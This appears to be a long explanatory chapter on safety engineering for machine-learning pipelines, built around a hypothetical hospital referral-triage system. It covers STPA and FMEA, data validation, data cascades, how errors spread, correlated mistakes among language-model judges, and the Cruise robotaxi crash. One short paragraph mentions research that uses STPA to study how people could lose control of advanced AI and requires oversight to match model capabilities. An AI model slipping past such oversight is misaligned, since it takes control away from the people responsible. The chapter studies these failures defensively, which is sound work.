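The last step of STPA is to explain the mistake. Every controller acts on a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. A person's process model is called a mental model. The nurse believed that the software had already assessed the letter, because her screen looks the same for "not yet scored" and "not urgent". The hospital therefore needs another requirement, that nobody may mark a letter as routine until the software has scored it.

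### What studies of AI systems found

*Beyond the ML Model* applies FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from written descriptions. The researchers interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such products, held workshops with 15 artists, and analysed three stages of the product's development and use. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
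|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

These totals are a poor measure of which method is more thorough, because the analyses were only illustrations and the same person led both, so ideas from one could easily have entered the other. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for the filtering requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. Neither analysis covered the inside of the image model, which the researchers found hard to divide into components.

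*From Silos to Systems* applies STPA to sepsis software, a case closer to the hospital example. The analysis found that a misdiagnosis can result when an imperfect alert meets a doctor who trusts it too much or misreads it. An audit of the model alone could have found its accuracy acceptable. The researchers also added a cause that standard STPA does not usually consider, that retraining or wider use may change what a system can do before its safeguards catch up. The software was still in development, and their main source was a published article about it. The analysis identifies possible failures but does not measure how often they happen.

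Some learned systems have no components for an FMEA to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery drone controlled by a single neural network, which had learned by trial and error to turn sensor readings directly into actions. They divided the flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method tests each phase under disturbances such as winds of up to 40 mph, delayed sensor readings or a view up to half blocked. Developers can use the results to limit where the drone may fly and decide what further training it needs. They acknowledge that the method gives no formal guarantee, and a disturbance that nobody thinks to test can still cause a crash.

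Researchers have also begun to use STPA to study how people could lose control of the most advanced AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses one hazard to derive the requirement that safeguards and oversight always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This requirement is sensible, but developers can meet it only if they can measure those capabilities.

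### Guessed probabilities and dependence on the analyst

In FMEA, analysts score how often each failure occurs, and they often add probabilities to a fault tree. Leveson and Thomas object that this treats failures as random events, which does not suit software or people. The hospital's risk model may make the same mistake every time it receives the same form, so its error rate depends on which letters arrive. The National Academies add that systems in open environments will encounter things that are new to them, such as a novel disease, and that software for detecting novelty is imperfect. Even forecasts for hardware can be badly wrong. A manufacturer expected a type of aircraft battery to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

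The hospital can replace some guesses with measurements, as long as it states how uncertain they are. If staff check 300 scanned letters and find no missing pages, the true rate of incomplete letters could still be as high as about 1 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). With 1,000 letters a week, that would mean about ten incomplete ones. The result applies only while the scanner and the kind of letters stay the same.

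A fault tree is useful even without numbers because it shows which single faults can defeat a backup. STPA assumes the worst conditions instead of using probabilities, so the team may have a long list of problems and no estimate of which are most likely. Leveson and Thomas rank the problems by how serious the losses could be. The National Academies also include likelihood when they describe how to prioritize safeguards. Rough estimates are enough to decide what to fix first, but they cannot show that the system is safe.

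The objection that the result depends on the analyst is harder to answer. Rismani and her co-authors acknowledge the problem in both studies. An analyst chooses what to include and may have an employer who wants a quick launch. It is also hard to check whether the list is complete, because the failures have not happened yet. *From Silos to Systems* recommends using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists.

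The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards.

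A stricter test is to give analysts a system that has already had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons of this kind only STPA found the cause, and that in every evaluation STPA found everything the older methods did and more. This is the developers' own summary, and the handbook gives few details, which weakens the evidence. The two studies by Rismani and her co-authors did not include such a test. A hospital could run one by withholding the details of a past incident from its analysts.

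### Choosing a method and reviewing the result

FMEA suits a process with clear steps, such as scanning and extraction, and the people who do the work can carry it out. A fault tree is better when one harm is serious enough to justify tracing every combination of causes. STPA suits systems in which people and software direct one another, but it requires someone who knows the whole system. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part. The hospital could start with STPA for the flag and the nurse, use FMEA for the scanner and the software that prepares the form, and draw a fault tree for the delayed urgent patient.

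A reviewer can recognise a superficial analysis without repeating it. Several of these warning signs come from the mistakes that Leveson and Thomas describe:

- The list of hazards contains causes, such as "scanner fault" or "nurse distracted", or vague phrases such as "unsafe operation".
- Some hazards have no link to a loss, or some unsafe control actions have no link to a hazard.
- The drawing has arrows labelled only "command" or "feedback", or leaves out people and the software that uses the output.
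- The analysis assumes that staff always follow instructions.
- Every failure is a missing or wrong output, and none concerns timing.
- The same control appears in every row, such as "the nurse checks", without evidence that she can detect that failure.
- The list has not changed since the hospital last changed the model, the software or the staffing.

Missing entries are harder to spot. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for describing how unsafe control actions arise, partly to help reviewers find gaps. A Japanese guidance note (向山, 2025) advises analysts to write down their reason when they drop an unsafe control action as clearly impossible. If the hospital's team had dropped the late flag and recorded the reason as "the model scores every letter on the same day", a reviewer could check that reason against the nurse's working hours and see that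 it was wrong.

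## Checking the data that enters the system

A hazard analysis of the hospital's system would reveal many faults that reach the risk model as ordinary-looking data. Conventional software often stops with an error when it receives unexpected input, but a model can compute a score from almost any set of numbers. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper from Google, noted that machine learning pipelines can "soldier on" with unexpected data. Data validation means automatically checking data before a model uses it. No single check finds every kind of fault, so the hospital first needs to know how its data could go wrong.

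### How data goes wrong

Suppose the hospital's laboratory switches from reporting haemoglobin in grams per decilitre to grams per litre. Every value rises tenfold, and the risk model still returns a score. A check on the plausible range would catch this, because nobody has a haemoglobin level of 130 grams per decilitre, but it would miss a clinic that starts entering the appointment date where it used to enter the letter date. The owner of a data source may rename, drop or redefine a field without telling the people who use it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes among the recurring causes of pipeline failure. The list introduces a design proposal and does not include how often each cause occurs.

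Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that even correcting input data can do harm. If a laboratory instrument read 10 percent too high while the hospital was collecting its training data, the risk model learned from the high readings. When the laboratory repairs the instrument, the readings drop and the model's scores become less accurate.

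Some types of model cannot process a blank, so software fills it with a default value, such as zero, an average or the word "none". *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper from Amazon, warns that a badly chosen default can change a model's predictions unexpectedly. The model also cannot distinguish a patient who has no symptoms from one whose letter the software failed to read. The hospital can preserve the distinction by adding a field that records whether the value was missing.

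Stale data can pass checks on format and range because it was once correct. If the nightly copy of test results fails, for example, the risk model receives yesterday's results, and only a check on their date would reveal the problem. Any table built from the old results will also be out of date.

Live data can also differ from training data because different software or people prepared it. The hospital's clerks may have typed in the symptoms for past referrals, while a language model extracts them from new letters. If the clerks wrote "weight loss" and the language model writes "lost 8 kg", the risk model may miss the symptom, and a test on the clerks' records will not reveal the problem. Engineers call this training-serving skew. Google's *Training-Serving Skew* recommends saving the model's live inputs and training the next version on them. Before launch, when there are no live inputs,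 the hospital can run old letters through the new software and compare the results with the clerks' records.

Problems can also arise after the model produces its output. Sculley and colleagues warned of undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. The hospital's monthly report of flag counts is an example if the maintainers don't know about it. When they lower the threshold, the model flags more letters, and managers may plan for a rise in urgent cases that never happened. The maintainers can prevent this by restricting access to the output and keeping a list of who uses it.

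In a feedback loop, a model's output affects the data that later versions learn from. Suppose the hospital retrains its risk model every year on the recorded outcomes of past referrals. A patient the model flags soon sees a specialist, who confirms a serious illness, and the hospital records the case as urgent. A patient with the same illness whom the model doesn't flag may wait months and then go to another hospital, leaving the case recorded as routine. The next version of the model learns from that record to treat similar referral letters as routine.

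Sculley and colleagues also described hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, a fault in one investment company's trading model can change how another company's model buys and sells. They suggested weakening direct loops by adding some randomness to the system's choices or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The hospital cannot leave urgent patients waiting for the sake of better data, but a second nurse could assess a random sample of letters without seeing the flags.

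### Hidden technical debt

Technical debt is a metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems accumulate debt that is hard to see because it lies in the connections between parts rather than in any one part's code. They summed up one cause as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so the weight training gives to one depends on all the others. If the hospital adds the number of previous referrals to the form and retrains the model, the weight on age may change too. The principle also applies to the training data, the threshold and almost every other setting.

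The principle is an exaggeration if taken literally, since changing the colour of the flag on the nurse's screen would not alter any score. It is more useful as a rule for testing: nobody should assume a change has only a local effect until a test confirms it.

In one of the paper's examples, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in its data. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products get worse. The paper draws on Google's experience and does not measure how often such failures happen.

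### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, looked for these problems in projects where mistakes could hurt people. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in fields including cancer detection, road safety and loans. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers defined a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which data problems cause harm later. The term covers wasted work and abandoned projects as well as errors that spread through a pipeline.

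Of the practitioners, 92 percent reported at least one data cascade, and 45.3 percent reported two or more in a single project. The researchers identified four types:

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | A drop of oil blurs a medical image, and the model mistakes the blur for cancer |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicts the wrong poaching sites because most past attacks are missing from its data |
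| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Partners who collect the data gain little from doing it well |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A team has to discard part or all of a dataset |

Some of the most severe cascades took two or three years to appear. Others began with training data that was too clean. Developers had trained models to detect eye disease using spotless images, and the models failed in use when images had small specks of dust.

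The 92 percent is a share of the people interviewed, not of AI projects. The researchers found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and asked them specifically about data quality. Many worked where little digital data existed, and 74 percent had to collect data from scratch. The percentages come from participants' own accounts. The study is good evidence that data cascades occurred in many settings in 2020, but it cannot be used to estimate a rate for AI systems in general.

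### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies found many of the same problems, although none measured whether these problems have become rarer. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, mainly in finance and online retail. Data faults were the dominant type of failure in six of the seven groups. Participants described tables that were out of date, contained wrong values or had never been filled. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another team learned of an empty input only because the model's throughput had dropped.

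Only two of the seven groups reported systematically checking data at its source, while six monitored the model's predictions. A change in the predictions can show that something is wrong, but staff then have to trace the cause through data that other teams manage. One participant described two busy weeks of searching before the team found a changed setting. Another said their team relied on colleagues for monitoring.

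A larger survey is less specific about data. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) questioned 91 practitioners, 70 percent of whom had encountered problems in live systems. Model performance was the first theme in their answers, at 38 percent, but it covers any trouble keeping outputs accurate, whether or not bad data was the cause.

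The most recent study, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), also found gaps in responsibility. It drew on interviews between April and June 2026 with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. Teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

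One engineer in that study could not write a script to detect misplaced lane markings and had too many markings to inspect by hand. The engineer's team trained a model on the data and reviewed the sequences on which the model's loss was unusually high. This method finds many wrong labels, but it can miss mistakes that occur throughout the data, because the model learned from labels with the same mistakes.

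Gopinath and colleagues found a newer problem, corrupted memory in AI agents that store information from one task and use it in later ones. One coding agent responded strangely until its users cleared its memory. Checks on the original data sources would have missed the problem because those sources contained no fault. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, too few to judge how common the problem is.

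Data faults persist even though tools for catching them exist. Google's data validation system already covered more than 700 pipelines when ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* summarised it. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) describes the technical methods for validation as strong but notes that earlier studies found organisational and cultural barriers. Its focus groups and interviews suggest some of these barriers, such as faults that start in one team's data and cause trouble for another team.

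All of these studies depend on faults that somebody found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one AI agent system over eight weeks, states that it could include only failures that were eventually detected.

### Google's review of its outages

Outages are easier to count than silent failures. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and by whether it arose because the pipeline was distributed, meaning that many computers had to coordinate their work. They concluded that machine learning was not at the centre of most outages.

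McGlohon's *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later slide deck from Google, reports that 30 percent of the outages in the review were inherent to machine learning and 40 percent were inherent to distributed systems. An outage can belong to both categories or to neither. The slides do not give the overlap, so the share that belonged to neither could be anywhere from 30 percent, if no outage belonged to both, to 60 percent, if every machine learning outage was also inherent to distributed systems.

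The review offers some support for Vardhan's claim that most failures start outside the model, because 70 percent of the outages were not inherent to machine learning. But it covers one pipeline at one company. In slides from 2021, Underwood acknowledged that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore first discovered in public. The review may be missing faults that made predictions worse without anyone noticing.

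McGlohon says the usual causes of failure include overloaded systems, new software that engineers have not properly tested, and unexpected interactions between systems. She advises testing changes to data as well as changes to software. Such testing is easy to overlook when the change happens outside the organisation, such as when a doctor's office redesigns its letters.

### A new letter template

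In the hypothetical hospital, several medical practices adopt a new template for referral letters that puts symptoms in a shaded box. The extraction software skips the box, so the language model finds no symptoms and leaves the symptoms field blank. The risk model cannot accept a blank, so another program replaces it with "none".

Of the 1,000 letters that arrive each week, 400 now use the new template, and 20 of those are urgent. The risk model used to flag 18 of these 20 letters. It still has each patient's age and test results, but without the symptoms it flags only 8. It continues to flag 27 of the 30 urgent letters in other formats. Its overall sensitivity therefore falls from 90 to 70 percent:

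| Weekly figure | Before the template | After the template |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters flagged | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms | 55 | 43 |
| All flagged letters | 100 | 78 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Blank symptom fields | 50 | 430 |
| Blanks left after the program fills them | 0 | 0 |

The system gives no warning, and its overall accuracy improves slightly because it raises 12 fewer false alarms and misses only 10 more urgent patients. The monthly report shows 22 percent fewer flags, so managers might offer fewer urgent appointments just as the model starts missing more of the patients who need them.

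#### Checking the form against a schema

A schema describes what each field may contain, including its type, its allowed values and whether it may be blank. If the hospital checks the form just before the risk model uses it, the form passes, because the program has already filled the blanks with "none", which is an allowed value. If the check runs before the program fills the blanks, and the schema forbids a blank symptom field, it stops all 430 letters. Staff can then complete them before the model scores them, as the hazard analysis required.

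This protection also produces false alarms. In a normal week, 50 letters have no symptoms to extract, for instance because a doctor refers a patient based on a blood test, so staff would have to look at about ten such letters every working day. According to TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine learning software project, an anomaly may be an error in the data or a natural change, so developers must decide whether to correct the data or update the schema. If the hospital's staff grow tired of the alarms and change the schema to allow blanks, they will also disable the check that would catch the next faulty template.

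#### Counting missing values

Google advises developers to check separately what a schema does not cover, such as the fraction of missing values. In the hospital, this fraction rises from 5 to 43 percent. An alarm set at 10 percent would catch the fault in the first week and would almost never go off by chance. As with the schema check, the hospital has to count the blanks before the program fills them in.

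The overall rate could hide a fault at a single practice. If only one practice used the new template and sent ten letters a week, the rate would rise from 5 to about 6 percent. The hospital could count blanks separately for each practice, but more comparisons produce more false alarms. If 100 practices each sent ten letters a week, an alarm set at three blanks would go off by chance about once a week. An alarm set at four would do so about once every ten weeks, and would still catch a practice whose letters all had blank fields. Neither alarm would detect a symptom that the software had filled in wrongly.

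#### Comparing distributions

The hospital can also compare how often each value occurs now with how often it occurred in a reference period. Let p(v) be the share of forms with the value v in the reference period, and q(v) the share this week. One simple measure of the difference is:

d = max |p(v) − q(v)|, where max is the largest value over all v

The share of forms that say "none" rises from 0.05 to 0.43, so d is 0.38. This check works even after the program has filled the blanks, because it counts "none" like any other value. But it would miss a fault that attached symptoms to the wrong patients, since the overall shares would stay the same. It could also raise an alarm during a flu epidemic, because the patients have changed even though the data is correct. If the hospital checks 20 fields every week and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect about ten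 false alarms a year.

Comparing the model's outputs is less sensitive in this case. The weekly number of flags falls from 100 to an average of 78, but chance alone often moves it by about 10 in either direction. An alarm set at 80 or fewer flags would go off by chance about once a year and would have only about a 60 percent chance of catching the fault in any given week. Holidays and seasonal illnesses would make the alarm less reliable.

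One team in the study by Leest and colleagues reduced its false alarms by waiting until several signals changed together, such as the share of missing values and the distribution of predictions. This could help the hospital avoid the alert fatigue that Naveed and colleagues found among practitioners. However, a combined alarm is more likely to miss a fault. In the weeks when the number of flags stayed above 80, it would not go off even though 43 percent of the symptom fields were blank. The hospital should therefore let a large rise in missing values trigger an alarm by itself, and use combined signals for smaller changes.

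#### Sending test letters

Staff can regularly send fictitious letters through the whole pipeline, starting at the scanner, and check whether the model still flags the urgent ones. Suppose they use 20 urgent letters that the model flagged before. If the letters are all in the old format, the model will flag them again, and the test will pass even though sensitivity on real letters is 70 percent. The model will flag fewer than half of the same letters if staff print them in the new template.

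The test therefore depends on somebody learning about the new template. The hospital could ask practices to announce changes, but some will forget, so staff should also add an example whenever they notice an unfamiliar format. False alarms should be rare because the correct answers are known. A language model may give slightly different outputs for the same letter, so staff should repeat a failed test before acting on it. They must also keep the fictitious patients out of the booking program.

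#### Repairing the fault

Counting missing values is the best first check because it takes little effort and catches this fault quickly. When the count reveals the fault, the hospital should review the affected letters, including those the model has already scored, since urgent patients may be waiting in the routine queue. It then has to repair the extraction software and stop recording unread symptoms as "none".

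Common responses to a drop in performance would not solve this problem. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* and found that they often retrained models on fresh data or went back to an earlier version. An earlier version of the risk model would receive the same faulty forms. A model retrained on those forms would learn that many patients with "none" in the symptom field are urgent. It might flag more of the affected letters, but it would also raise more false alarms for patients who really have no symptoms. When somebody repaired the extraction software, the inputs would change again, and the hospital would have to retrain the model once more.

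## Calculating how an error spreads through a pipeline

No check on incoming data will catch every fault, so the hospital also needs to estimate how many urgent patients an error would affect by the end of the pipeline. The hospital's figures are again invented.

### Stages in series

Suppose the extraction software reads 98 percent of urgent letters correctly. When it does, the language model fills in a correct form 97 percent of the time, and when the form is correct, the risk model flags the patient 95 percent of the time. The share of urgent letters that pass all three stages is:

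0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.903

The pipeline fails to flag about 5 of the 50 urgent letters each week. Losses grow quickly with the number of stages. Ten stages that each succeeded 97 percent of the time would together handle only 74 percent of letters correctly.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The hospital must have measured all three rates on urgent letters, because a model can do well on the 950 routine letters and badly on the urgent ones. Each later rate must apply to letters that the earlier stages handled correctly. If the hospital measured the risk model on live forms, some of its misses would come from faulty forms, and the multiplication would count those errors twice. The formula also treats every output as either right or wrong and assumes that any error leads to a missed patient. The rates must also stay the same, but they shifted when medical practices changed their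 letter template.

### Shared causes, recovery and amplification

Several stages may have trouble with the same letters. Suppose 2 percent of urgent letters are too difficult for the extraction software, 3 percent for the language model and 5 percent for the risk model. If these are all different letters, the hospital misses 10 percent of urgent patients. If the risk model also fails on every letter that the other two fail on, perhaps because those letters are badly written, the hospital misses only 5 percent. A shared cause of failure can therefore make a chain of stages more reliable than multiplying their success rates would suggest. It makes duplicate checks less reliable, because they are more likely to miss the same mistakes.

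A later stage can also make up for an earlier error. The risk model may flag a patient whose form lacks a symptom, because the age and test results already suggest an urgent case. If it flagged 40 percent of urgent patients with faulty forms, as it did after the template change, the calculation would become:

0.951 × 0.95 + 0.049 × 0.40 = 0.923

Here 0.951 is the share of correct forms (0.98 × 0.97) and 0.049 is the share of faulty ones. The hospital would miss about 4 urgent patients a week instead of 5. Staff can measure the recovery rate by removing symptoms from old forms and counting how many of those forms the model still flags.

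Errors can also multiply. A scanner that feeds two sheets at once normally damages one letter. But suppose the scanner handles letters in batches of 50 and the extraction software assumes that each letter has two pages. If a double feed loses one page, the software joins the second page of each letter to the first page of the next until the batch ends. This affects about 25 letters on average, so two double feeds a week would damage about 50 forms instead of 2. A count of blank fields might look normal, because the fields would contain other patients' symptoms. AI agents that exchange messages can multiply an error in a similar way.

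### Two checkers that miss the same letters

The hospital could add a second language model that reads every letter separately, and have staff look at a letter if either model considers it urgent. Let p be the share of urgent letters that each model misses, and r the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0. If both models always miss the same letters, r is 1. The probability that both miss an urgent letter is:

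P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

One way to understand the formula is to imagine that the models behave identically on a share r of the letters and independently on the rest. On the first group, both miss with probability p, and on the second with probability p². Adding r·p and (1 − r)·p² gives the formula above. With p = 0.10, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both miss | Urgent letters missed per week |
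|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0 |

A small shared blind spot can produce a high correlation. If one urgent letter in 20 is missing the page that mentions the symptom, both models will miss that letter. If each model also misses 5 percent of the complete letters, independently of the other, then p is about 0.10 and r is about 0.5. About half of each model's misses come from missing pages, and any additional model would miss those letters too.

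*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same limit for majority votes. If all voters behave identically on a share r of the cases, adding voters cannot push the error rate below r·p, which is 5 percent in this example. According to the paper, r alone does not determine this limit. Two groups of models with the same average correlation can have different limits, because the limit depends on how many cases most of the group gets wrong at once.

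A second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 55 routine letters a week, staff could have to review up to 110. The formula for joint misses also applies when the second checker is a nurse, though her miss rate may change once she knows software has already checked the letter.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Recent studies have found correlations well above zero, even between models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used language models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Some were open-weight models, which anybody can download, and others were frontier models, the most capable available. The researchers compared them on the same 400 pairs of answers:

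| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The frontier models from three companies made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With p = 0.08 and r = 0.56, the formula for two checkers gives a similar figure of about 7.4, because both would be wrong on 4.8 percent of pairs instead of 0.6 percent.

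Pairs of one frontier and one open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. Mixing the two kinds therefore gave more independent evidence, but the three frontier models had the most accurate majority vote in this test. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did best. A hospital choosing a second model has to consider both its accuracy and its correlation with the first.

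Statisticians convert the correlation between n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On a larger set of 1,133 pairs, the ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

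Both studies may overstate the problem. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. A wrong reference answer would also create a false shared error, because every judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10 percent of the reference answers barely changed the estimated correlation between open-weight judges' errors. Frontier judges make far fewer errors, so a few wrong reference answers could affect the estimate for them much more.

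Other research nevertheless supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. This percentage measures something different from r because it excludes every question that either model got right. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

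A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote offered no way to tell which one.

Long before language models, engineers tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results, but an experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that the teams' programs often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the idea with programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. A vote of five programs raised average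 reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of that gain.

None of these studies used referral letters, so the hospital should measure the correlation itself. It can test both models on 200 past letters from patients who proved to be urgent. If each model misses 20, they should share about 2 misses if their errors are independent and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Where the shared misses have an obvious cause, such as a lost page, a page counter will help more than another language model.

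### Lost uncertainty and hard thresholds

A stage often passes on its best guess without saying how uncertain it was. Suppose a letter is hard to read, and the language model estimates a 60 percent chance that it says "no weight loss" and a 40 percent chance that it says "weight loss". The form has room for only one answer, so the model enters "no weight loss". The risk model gives that form a score of 0.10, below the threshold of 0.30. With weight loss on the form, the score would have been 0.70. If the pipeline had kept both possibilities and weighted them, the score would have been:

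0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.34

This is above the threshold, so the patient would have received a flag.

The threshold also discards information. A patient with a score of 0.29 looks the same on the nurse's screen as one with a score of 0.01, and a trivial change in the input can move a score from 0.29 to 0.31 and reverse the result. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) suggest checkpoints that stop a very uncertain output and send it to a person or a fallback procedure. Their chapter proposes research and does not test the idea. Such a checkpoint helps only if the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are reasonably accurate, which the hospital would have to check against letters with known contents.

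### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, ran over her and stopped. Its software then acted immediately on a wrong classification, and the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

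According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car was designed to choose its response to a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

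| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.8 | She enters its lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
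| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop |

The engineering consultancy Exponent identified three errors that together led the car to keep moving, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to determine where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and exactly where the car was. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, so a search for broken parts would not have explained the crash.

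Staying still unnecessarily would have blocked a lane, while moving could have killed the woman. If Cruise had considered dragging somebody 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should have moved only when the chance that somebody was underneath was below 1 in 100,000. The chance was far higher than that because the car had just lost track of a pedestrian and hit something, but the label "side impact" included none of this information.

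The car also moved too soon for anyone to intervene. It waited only a twentieth of a second, and remote staff connected when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their approval to move. It stopped because a separate check detected a wheel slipping against the woman's legs. The check could not recognise a person and treated the slip as a problem with the car's movement, but without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

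Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car still. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, repeats the claim about the update but does not report a test by the agency. Cruise had ceased operations by then, so its cars will provide no further evidence from public roads.

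### Valid formats with wrong content

A form that gives another patient's symptoms would pass the hospital's schema check, because its format is right.

*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tests how well format checks reflect the quality of the content. The study used one language model, GLM-5.2, in a three-stage pipeline that made a decision, audited it and escalated problems. The pipeline ran on 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies, with complete evidence and with evidence that Rahman had compressed, partly removed or made contradictory. Damaging the evidence lowered the success rate in all nine comparisons, but the share of outputs in the correct format never fell and usually rose.

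Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage noticed the damage every time, but the escalation stage never recovered from it. In the hospital, software that detects a missing page likewise helps little unless somebody can obtain the page. Rahman's definition of success relies on the model's own judgement of whether its output was valid, so a model that correctly rejected poor evidence could count as a failure. The result is good evidence that a correctly formatted output can have faulty content, but not of how often the decisions were wrong.

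### Slow components and repeated retries

A component can cause trouble by slowing down, even if it produces no errors. Suppose the hospital's software processes four letters at a time and each takes two minutes, including a search for old test results. It handles 120 letters an hour, so a day with 200 letters takes less than two hours. If the search slows down and each letter takes ten minutes, the software handles only 24 an hour, and the same 200 letters take more than eight hours. Some flags will appear after the nurse has gone home.

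*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found similar effects in reports from real systems. In eight of ten incidents involving timeouts, one slow tool reduced the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 percent within minutes. The coordinating software kept each request open while it waited for the tool, which used up memory and blocked other requests.

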